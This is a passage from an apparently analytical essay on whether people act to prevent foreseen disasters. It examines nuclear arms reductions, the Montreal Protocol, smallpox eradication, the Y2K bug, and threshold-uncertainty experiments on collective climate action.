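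Nuclear weapons have not prevented every attack on their owners. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that are thought to have nuclear missions, and the same year Ukrainian drones damaged several nuclear-capable Russian bombers. The fighting stayed conventional in both conflicts, which supporters of deterrence see as a success. But SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said in the institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that such events are "challenging nuclear deterrence logic".

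### The case for calling it a success

An optimist could conclude from the same history that people responded rather well. They got rid of more than four out of five warheads. Under a deal that ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia sold the United States uranium from the equivalent of about 20,000 dismantled warheads, and American power stations used it as fuel. South Africa took apart the six bombs it had built. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. In 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. His forecast was typical of the gloomy predictions Schubert had in mind, since it left out the treaties, export controls and pressure from allies that followed.

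Above all, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a long peace is quite likely even when the yearly risk is substantial. If the chance of nuclear war in any year is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Two or more countries have had the bomb for the 77 years since the Soviet test of 1949.

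| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, a level few people would call acceptable, the chance of avoiding one for this long would still have been only slightly under half. The real risk has surely varied, and was much higher in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s. Still, we cannot tell from the absence of nuclear war alone whether the world had solved the problem or was moderately lucky.

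The cuts are also a poor measure of the danger. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia using about 4,400 warheads could starve more than five billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The two countries' usable stockpiles alone contain enough weapons for such a war. Other scientists doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough to have this effect. In June 2026, Haggag told AFP that nuclear dangers were rising even though there were fewer weapons (*World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*).

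It is also doubtful how much of the reduction was a response to the danger. Many of the discarded weapons were obsolete or expensive to guard, and the biggest cuts came when the Cold War ended and neither side had much use for the weapons. Yet leaders could have kept them, as they have kept many others, and they spent years negotiating inspections that their armed forces disliked. The effort probably achieved a good deal that would not have happened otherwise, particularly in keeping down the number of nuclear-armed states. But the nuclear powers have fallen far short of what they promised in 1968 and 2000, and they have made hardly any progress for about 15 years.

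### What protest achieved in the 1980s

Large numbers of people demanded nuclear disarmament in the early 1980s. Up to a million gathered in New York on 12 June 1982 to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and voters approved a freeze in almost all the states that held a referendum on it that year. In Western Europe, millions marched in October 1983 against new American missiles that NATO was about to install. The movement's most visible demand, to stop these missiles, failed. The missiles began to arrive a few weeks later, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks.

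The protesters affected how Western leaders talked about nuclear weapons and probably how soon they negotiated. Ronald Reagan had come to office promising a military build-up, but in a radio address in April 1982 he told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you". In the same address he first said that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought", the sentence that the three leaders repeated in Shenzhen. Talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982. Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that public pressure helped persuade Reagan's administration to negotiate. The European movement also helped popularize the "zero option", under which neither side would have any medium-range missiles. Reagan adopted it as his proposal in 1981, and six years later it became the basis of the INF treaty.

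Reagan's supporters argue that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles because NATO had installed missiles of its own to trade, and that the protests only encouraged Moscow to wait in the hope that it wouldn't have to give up anything in return. Some evidence supports this, since Soviet negotiators conceded little while they still hoped to stop the deployment. But NATO's missiles had been in place for more than three years before the treaty, and the Soviet leadership changed in that time. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons, and accepted inspections of a kind his predecessors had refused.

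The marches could put little direct pressure on Moscow, where the authorities harassed independent peace campaigners. Scientists had more access. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced how American and Soviet researchers who knew one another helped persuade Gorbachev to pause nuclear tests. In 1986 he allowed a private American group to set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had argued for decades that such monitoring was a cover for spying.

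## Ozone, smallpox and the year 2000 computer bug: warnings that were acted on

Governments and companies have averted some of the disasters that experts warned of. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, eradicated smallpox, and repaired computers that would have misread the year 2000. These cases are the best evidence for Adams and Schubert's view. But in each case the main participants stood to gain more than they spent, and some would have gained even if they had acted alone.

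### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because these gases are stable and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made CFCs dangerous. The gases last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer.

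Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but the theory was widely reported, and American consumers bought fewer spray cans. The cans became less profitable, which softened the industry's opposition to regulation and pushed companies to look for other propellants. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most sprays, and a few other countries did the same. Elsewhere little changed, and companies kept finding new uses for CFCs, such as cleaning electronics. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

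Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by at least a third since the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland had expected a slow, worldwide thinning, and no model had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Researchers later found that clouds in the very cold air there help chlorine destroy ozone. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole when governments met in Montreal in September 1987, and the decisive measurements from research aircraft came out only after the meeting.

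In the Montreal Protocol, rich countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998–99. This would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for decades and chlorine would have kept building up. But in 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all of them, whereas the climate talks require consensus. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed this procedure among the treaty's main innovations.

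The Montreal Protocol has done well by both standards for judging a response. Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated what would have happened without action, assuming that CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their model, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

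### Why it paid to join

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. The first 46 countries to ratify the protocol included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The economist Scott Barrett pointed out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

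The United States expected to gain from cutting its CFCs even if no other country did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost $21 billion. The benefits to Americans would be about $3,575 billion if every country took part, and about $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost, if the United States acted alone. Most of this was the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer, some of them well into the twenty-second century, so the figures depend heavily on how the agency valued lives and discounted the future. But acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated the benefits fifty-fold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, gave this balance of costs and benefits as the main reason the United States embraced the ozone treaty so much more readily than the Kyoto Protocol. In a longer version of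 the article, he noted that acting alone was worthwhile for some other countries too.

In the ten-country example, the United States would be a country whose benefit from its own payment, *b*, is greater than the cost, *c*, so it had no temptation to free ride. The same was not obviously true of poorer countries. China and India had hardly begun to use CFCs and wanted cheap refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. If they had stayed out of the treaty and expanded production, they could eventually have cancelled out much of what its members achieved.

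The protocol responded by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argued that such a ban can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, even when the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose each of the ten countries still saves 4 billion dollars by not paying, but now loses 0.8 billion in trade for every other country that has joined.

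| Other countries that have joined | Saved by staying out (billions) | Trade lost by staying out (billions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 | Stay out |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | Either |
| 7 | 4 | 5.6 | Join |
| 9 | 4 | 7.2 | Join |

The trade ban made joining the better choice for a country once more than five others had joined, whereas without it staying out was always better. Recruiting the first few members was hard, especially since an early member also lost trade with every country still outside. The protocol reduced that risk by taking effect only once at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

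A threat to stop trading works only if other countries believe it, and a ban usually also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett thought this threat was credible because of "trade leakage". If members cut production while others did not, factories would move to non-members and sell their products back to members. Members therefore had a reason of their own to keep those products out. They never had to use the ban against a major country. They also planned to ban products, such as electronics, that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Experts found this unworkable. Barrett thought the restrictions fairly obviously broke world trade rules against discrimination, though no country had complained.

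In 1990 rich members set up the Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. They had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Because both faced the trade ban and the offer of money at the same time, we can't tell which mattered more to their decisions. Barrett argued that payments alone would have achieved little, because they replace the problem of getting countries to cut CFCs with the problem of getting rich countries to pay. In his view, the payments mattered partly because they made the threat fair, since it is hard to justify punishing a poor country for refusing to bear a cost it cannot afford.

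The trade threat also helped with compliance. In the mid-1990s Russia announced that it could not stop making CFCs on time. Other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and donors later paid to close its CFC factories.

Knowledge was necessary, because without Molina and Rowland nobody would have had a reason to give up CFCs, but it doesn't explain which countries led and which resisted. European governments had access to the same research as the American one, yet Britain and France opposed deep cuts for most of the negotiations, when their chemical companies exported CFCs and had made less progress on substitutes. The discovery of the ozone hole probably made everyone more willing to act. Favourable costs explain why the United States was prepared to act without waiting for the others, and the trade ban and the fund brought in countries for which the costs had looked less favourable.

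### Recovery and violations

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old CFCs are still in the air. Scientists in the 2022 UN assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In November 2025 US government scientists projected that the Antarctic hole would recover around the late 2060s, as quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and may revise these dates.

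The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in recent decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, attributed the growth to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which traps the cold air in which ozone breaks down. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-destroying chemicals in the air were still as high as in 2000. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

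Some companies have broken the rules. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, which nobody was supposed to be making after 2010, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Manufacturers there had apparently gone back to using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back.

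The damage was probably small, because the violation came to light early. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* describes simulations in which the extra emissions up to that time made almost no difference to the ozone hole's recovery. Recovery was delayed by about two years in a worse scenario, where companies had put several times as much CFC-11 into foam as had escaped, and took ten more years to stop. CFCs are harder for a government to hide than a nuclear warhead in a van, because they leak and instruments in other countries can detect them.

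A legal exemption may now do more harm than the cheating. The protocol doesn't restrict chemicals that companies use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that negotiators had assumed only 0.5 percent of feedstocks would escape and production would decline. Instead, use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes, according to Down To Earth's account of the study. At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven). Members could close the gap by amending the protocol, as they did in 2016 to cut back hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

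### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. People had known how to prevent it since 1796, when the English doctor Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine. By the middle of the century most rich countries had got rid of it at home, since a country that vaccinates its population gets most of the benefit itself. But they had to keep vaccinating as long as travellers could bring the virus back.

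In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. Members agreed the next year but provided little money. In 1966 they approved a bigger budget with two votes to spare, and the intensified programme began in 1967 under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers at first tried to vaccinate nearly everyone, then found they could stop outbreaks faster by searching for cases and vaccinating the people around each one. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

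Eradicating a disease is a public good that depends on the country that does the least. If nine countries out of ten eliminate smallpox and the tenth doesn't, all ten must keep vaccinating. This resembles the ten-country coordination game. No country gains by leaving the work to the others, because their efforts achieve little unless it does its part.

Treating eradication as a coordination game assumes that every country values it enough to pay for it. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* also describes a case in which eliminating the disease is worthwhile for the world but not for the last country that has it. The others must then pay or press that country to finish. Something like this happened in Ethiopia, where the local strain of smallpox killed only about one patient in a hundred and health officials had more urgent concerns, such as malaria. The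 government did not agree to take part until 1971, and foreign donors then bore most of the cost.

Rich countries had good reason to pay for smallpox eradication. The campaign cost about $300 million, of which about a third came from abroad. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* cites an estimate that eradication prevents 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries and is worth about $1,070 million a year worldwide, so it repaid its cost in under four months. Industrialised countries save about $350 million a year on vaccination alone. In 1968 the United States spent roughly $150 million protecting itself from a disease it had not had since 1949, and complications from the vaccine killed nine people there. A single year without vaccination was worth several times the few tens of millions of dollars it gave to the campaign over more than a decade.

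The same calculation explains much of the cooperation between the Cold War rivals. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox in the 1930s but still vaccinated its whole population, and in the winter of 1959–60 a traveller returning from India started an outbreak in Moscow. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States provided money and experts. Neither country became less secure when the other helped to vaccinate people in India or West Africa, and neither had to trust the other's promises, because WHO could test the vaccine and count the cases. Arms control had neither of these advantages. Despite the cooperation, the Soviet military was stockpiling the smallpox virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992.

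People had known for centuries that smallpox was deadly, so knowledge of the stakes can't explain why countries eradicated it when they did. They succeeded after the task became cheaper and easier. By the 1960s manufacturers could freeze-dry the vaccine so that it survived in hot countries, and a cheap forked needle made it easy to give. The virus was also unusually easy to stop because no animal carried it, nearly every patient developed a visible rash, and one dose of vaccine protected a person for years.

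WHO's malaria campaign shows how much these things matter. It began in 1955 with strong American backing and far more money than the smallpox campaign had, and the dangers of malaria were just as well known as those of smallpox. But mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT, no vaccine existed, and WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Smallpox is still the only human disease people have eradicated. Governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, but it was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

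### The year 2000 bug

When computer memory was expensive, programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. Such a program would read 2000 as 00 and might treat it as 1900. To find the age of somebody born in 1965, for example, it would subtract 65 from 0 and get minus 65. The same error could upset interest payments, expiry dates and maintenance schedules. Bob Bemer, an American programmer, warned about it in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. This was partly sensible, since they expected to replace much of their software before 2000, though they often didn't.

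Each organisation could fix its own systems and keep most of the benefit. A bank that repaired its software could pay the right interest on 1 January 2000 even if its competitors couldn't. Organisations also depended on one another for services such as electricity, but power companies had their own reasons to keep their generators running, and large firms could demand proof of readiness from their suppliers. There was little temptation to free ride, because another organisation's repairs would not fix one's own payroll program. Governments also could not postpone the deadline.

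To deal with the year 2000 bug, governments mainly had to spread information. Companies feared lawsuits if they told others which products had failed their tests, so in 1998 the US Congress limited their liability for such statements. On New Year's Eve 1999, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at an air force base in Colorado, in case a computer error looked like an attack. The US Department of Commerce estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the problem in total.

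Very little went wrong. The Pentagon temporarily could not process pictures from some of its spy satellites. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Many people took the lack of serious trouble as a sign that experts had exaggerated the danger. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money was wasted. Countries such as Italy had started late and spent far less, and many small businesses had done almost nothing, but few had serious trouble. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the repairs, replied in the *Guardian* in 2019 that the bug was real and that programmers had fixed many faults that would have caused failures.

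Both can be right, because they answer different questions. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, 50 of which contain a fault, and checking each program costs $10,000. Checking everything costs $10 million. If repairing a program after it fails costs $50,000, waiting is cheaper, at $2.5 million. But if each failure also stops the business for a week and costs another $1 million, waiting costs $52.5 million. Advance checks therefore made sense for banks, hospitals and power grids, but much less sense for a small shop's accounts.

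The experience of countries that spent little on year 2000 repairs shows that work on many systems could have waited, but not that work on the essential ones could have, since those countries relied less on computers and got repaired software from the same international suppliers. Most likely the core repairs were necessary and organisations overspent on the rest. Managers had reason to be too cautious, because they would be blamed for a failure if they had skipped the checks, but few people would blame them for a large bill from consultants.

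Of the three cases, knowledge came closest to being enough with the year 2000 bug. Once managers understood the problem, self-interest gave them most of the motivation they needed to fix it. Schubert also uses it as an example, and it fits the claim about forecasters rather well.

### Did people succeed only because the incentives were favourable?

Daniel Magraw objected to Sunstein's explanation in a comment published with the article. He criticized cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and thought that governments may also act for other reasons. The American ban on spray cans gives him some support. Officials adopted it nine years before the treaty and long before anyone had priced the benefits at more than a trillion dollars, and consumers who gave up their sprays could not have expected this to protect their own skin. But the sacrifice was small, because roll-on deodorants and other propellants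 were cheap.

Another objection is that the incentives look favourable mainly in hindsight. Barrett accepted that the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer were "unusually favourable", but insisted that the treaty "made a huge difference." In 1987 nobody was selling good substitutes for many uses of CFCs. Companies developed them quickly because the protocol guaranteed that customers would need them, much as subsidies created a market for solar panels. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) later credited the treaty's success to credible sanctions, well-designed enforcement and a clear goal. On this view, negotiators can create some of the incentives that a problem lacks.

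This seems right, but it helps most where a remedy is already nearly worthwhile. Members could credibly threaten to stop trading in CFCs because only a few products contained them, whereas a similar threat over carbon dioxide would have to cover almost everything countries make. The Multilateral Fund was affordable because a few billion dollars bought protection that the United States alone valued in the trillions. WHO could pay for the last stages of smallpox eradication for similar reasons.

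In all three cases, the countries and companies that led the work expected to come out ahead, and where others did not, someone who would gain could afford to pay them. The cases therefore don't show what people do when a remedy costs each of them more than it returns. They show that people sometimes act to prevent a disaster they foresee, but they are much weaker evidence that people will make a large sacrifice when most of the benefit goes to others.

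## Experiments in which groups must pay to avert a disaster

Researchers have used laboratory experiments to test whether groups will pay to avert a disaster that every member knows is coming. Players have real money and lose much of it unless they jointly pay enough to prevent this. The researchers can make the disaster worse, or hide the exact point at which it begins, while keeping everything else the same. Groups usually succeeded when they knew exactly how much they had to pay. When they knew how bad the disaster would be but not the point at which it would begin, they usually did worse, and in some experiments cooperation collapsed.

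### Six players and a known target

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. The target was €120, so each player's fair share was €2 a round, or €20 in total. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost their savings with a probability that the researchers had announced at the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

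| Chance of losing savings if the group misses the target | Kept after paying a fair share and reaching the target | Kept on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, the players were right not to reach the target, since reaching it would have cost them more than they stood to lose on average. At 50 percent, they had nothing to gain on average by reaching it. Only the result at 90 percent is clearly a collective failure. Half the groups missed the target, although reaching it would have left each player €16 better off on average than if nobody had paid.

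These groups failed even though free riding was not always the better choice. If the other five had paid €100 between them, the sixth would do better to pay the last €20 than to face a 90 percent risk of losing everything. But each player also gained if somebody else paid more than a fair share, and the players could not discuss who would pay. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* and noted that groups in this type of game often come close to the target but still miss it.

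Communication helps groups reach the target. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni and colleagues (2011) made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players could then choose how much to pay, those who had kept their money continued to pay less. But groups whose members could announce how much they planned to give were much more likely to reach the target, because the richer players offered to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

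### How a known threshold changes the game

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let every group communicate and varied what the players knew about the disaster. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €20 they could not spend and €11 to spend on chips for a joint project. A player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every player in the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. The instructions did not mention climate change.

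Without the threat of a loss, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns only 5, though it brings the group 50 cents in total. An expensive chip loses money even for the group as a whole, which gets back 50 cents for every euro spent.

If the group must buy 150 chips to avoid the loss, and nine players buy 15 each, the tenth does better by buying 15 too. That player spends €6, receives €7.50 from the project and ends with €32.50. A tenth player who buys nothing saves €6, but the group stops at 135 chips and everybody loses €15, which leaves that player with €22.75. The known threshold has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Barrett, who had worked out the theory beforehand, wrote that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." But the outcome in which nobody buys any chips is also stable, since one player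 can't reach 150 alone, and it leaves everyone with only €16.

In another version, a computerized wheel picked the threshold after the players had paid, with every value between 100 and 200 chips equally likely. The group could be certain of avoiding the loss only by buying all 200 chips, which would leave each player with €30, still far better than €16. But between 100 and 200, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. Including the usual 5 cents, a player who pays €1 for an expensive chip gets back 20 cents, while the group as a whole gains €2.

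| What the other nine players do | Player's result from doing the same | Player's best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold of 150: each buys 15 chips | €32.50 | €22.75, by buying nothing |
| Threshold between 100 and 200: each buys 20 chips | €30.00 | €38.00 on average, by buying only the cheap chips |

When the threshold is uncertain, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others. If all ten do so, they can buy at most 100 cheap chips, too few to reduce the risk. Each cheap chip then returns only 5 cents, so the cheap chips aren't worth buying either. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though everybody knows how bad the disaster is and would prefer to prevent it.

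The results were close to what the theory predicted. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and a single player who gave much less than promised caused each of the two failures. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold was known, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, nine groups were sure to lose and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of losing. Groups bought 151 chips on average when they knew the threshold and 77 when they didn't. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, the results were much the same as when only the threshold was.

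Confusion about the odds does not seem to explain the collapse. Players' average guess for the threshold was close to the true average of 150, and most players did not say afterwards that they regretted their choice.

The size of the loss still matters. With a threshold of 150, a player who bought nothing while the others did their part would gain €5.25 before counting the loss. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was large enough to deter that. If the loss could have been as small as €2 or €3, uncertainty about it might have done more harm.

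People paid more when they faced an uncertain disaster than when they faced none. Groups bought an average of 77 chips when the threshold was uncertain, compared with 49 in a version without a threshold, described in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014). Theory predicted zero in both cases. This gives Schubert's claim some support, since the players did more than a forecaster who assumed pure self-interest would have expected. But most of them bought only cheap chips or none, so the extra effort hardly reduced the risk. The researchers compared this with the small cuts that countries made under the Kyoto Protocol.

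### How much uncertainty is too much

The same theory predicts how precisely players must know the threshold. Suppose the threshold lies in a range *R* chips wide, missing it costs each player *L*, and a chip costs *c* and returns *b* to its buyer. Within the range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*. Buying one is worthwhile if *b* + *L*/*R* is at least *c*, so *R* can be at most *L*/(*c* − *b*). In the experiment this limit was 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. An expensive chip, which costs €1, has an expected return to its buyer of €1.55 if the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.80 if it is 20.

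In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five versions of the experiment, two of them from 2012, with ten groups in each. Before paying, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution. The table gives average totals per group.

| Threshold (chips) | Proposed | Pledged | Given | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss |
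|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The drop came where the theory predicted, between threshold ranges of ten and 20 chips. When the range was 145–155, the six groups that did not eliminate the risk still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When it was 140–160, no group had any chance. The best group bought 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold.

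We can't apply the figure of 15.8 chips to the climate, because it depends on the payoffs. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, the same formula would allow a range of 100 chips, and buying all 200 would have been stable even with the widest uncertainty. So a worse disaster could, in theory, make up for a more uncertain threshold. But each player's own loss would have to be large compared with the cost of the next chip, which a huge loss shared among many countries does not guarantee.

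### Early warnings

Scientists hope to detect early warning signals that an ice sheet or another natural system is approaching a tipping point, where a small further change causes a large and possibly irreversible one. Such signals could reduce the uncertainty about where the tipping point lies, but they would arrive after countries had spent years acting without them. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether they would still help. The experiment again had groups of six play ten rounds, this time with 240 people recruited at the University of Western Australia. Each player had 40 dollars and would lose 90 percent of any savings if the group missed the threshold. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

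| What players knew about the threshold | Average paid by group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly increased payments in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss rose from 42 to 61 percent, but this could have been due to luck, since there were only ten groups in each version. The vaguer warning had no clear effect. Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Paying $132 would have removed the risk and cost each player only $2 more, but just two of the ten groups paid that much.

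Groups facing the widest uncertainty did much better here than in Magdeburg, where such groups had almost no chance of avoiding the loss. One likely reason is that the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, so even the first dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg did not. Some of the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found therefore probably depended on how they set up the game.

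A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a follow-up experiment with 750 people recruited online. They played in groups of five, and each member had 40 tokens worth 50 pence apiece. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was really between 145 and 155. These groups paid far more after the warning, and all of them reached 100 tokens, compared with 80 percent of the groups that received no warning. But only 36 percent reached 150, which was not significantly better than the 28 percent among groups that had faced a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start.

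The late warning left them little time. Each player could pay at most four tokens a round, so a group of five could pay at most 100 in the last five rounds. A group that had paid 60 by halfway, roughly in line with the theory's recommendation before the warning, needed another 90 to reach 150, so nearly everyone had to pay the maximum in every remaining round.

Two other results from the follow-up complicate the claim that groups fail because of uncertainty. When groups knew from the start that they needed 150 tokens, only 64 percent succeeded, though all succeeded when they needed 100. To reach 150, the average player had to give up three quarters of the endowment, which left 10 tokens. A player who paid nothing and suffered the loss was left with 4, so cooperation still left players better off, but not by much. And when groups knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150, they paid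 about as much as when they knew it was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues suggested that this range was too narrow to reduce payments.

Uncertainty about the threshold made groups less successful in several experiments, but the size of the effect varied a lot. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a working paper by Dannenberg and colleagues, reported that all groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and that uncertainty was most harmful when players knew neither the threshold nor the probability of each value. Uncertainty about real climate thresholds may be worse than the kind most players faced, because nobody knows those probabilities.

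### What players promised and what they gave

When the threshold was very uncertain, players promised more and gave less. They needed 200 chips to be safe, but on average they proposed 166, pledged 158 and bought 77. Players said they proposed less than 200 because they thought a lower figure was more believable and more likely to persuade others to pay.

The players also used their pledges differently. When the threshold was known, 71 percent said they mainly wanted to tell the others honestly what they would give or to build trust. When it was somewhere between 100 and 200, 66 percent said they mainly wanted to get the others to give more, and 41 percent had no trust at all that the others would keep their pledges, compared with 2 percent when the threshold was known. Hurlstone and colleagues found a similar gap between proposals, pledges and payments when people played repeatedly, and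 it widened as the uncertainty increased.

Governments' pledges under the Paris Agreement also fall short of its goal, and their policies fall short of the pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg think that uncertainty about the danger point explains this pattern. It may be part of the reason, but a government can also miss its target because voters reject a fuel tax or an industry blocks a law. We can't tell from the resemblance to the experiments alone which cause matters more.

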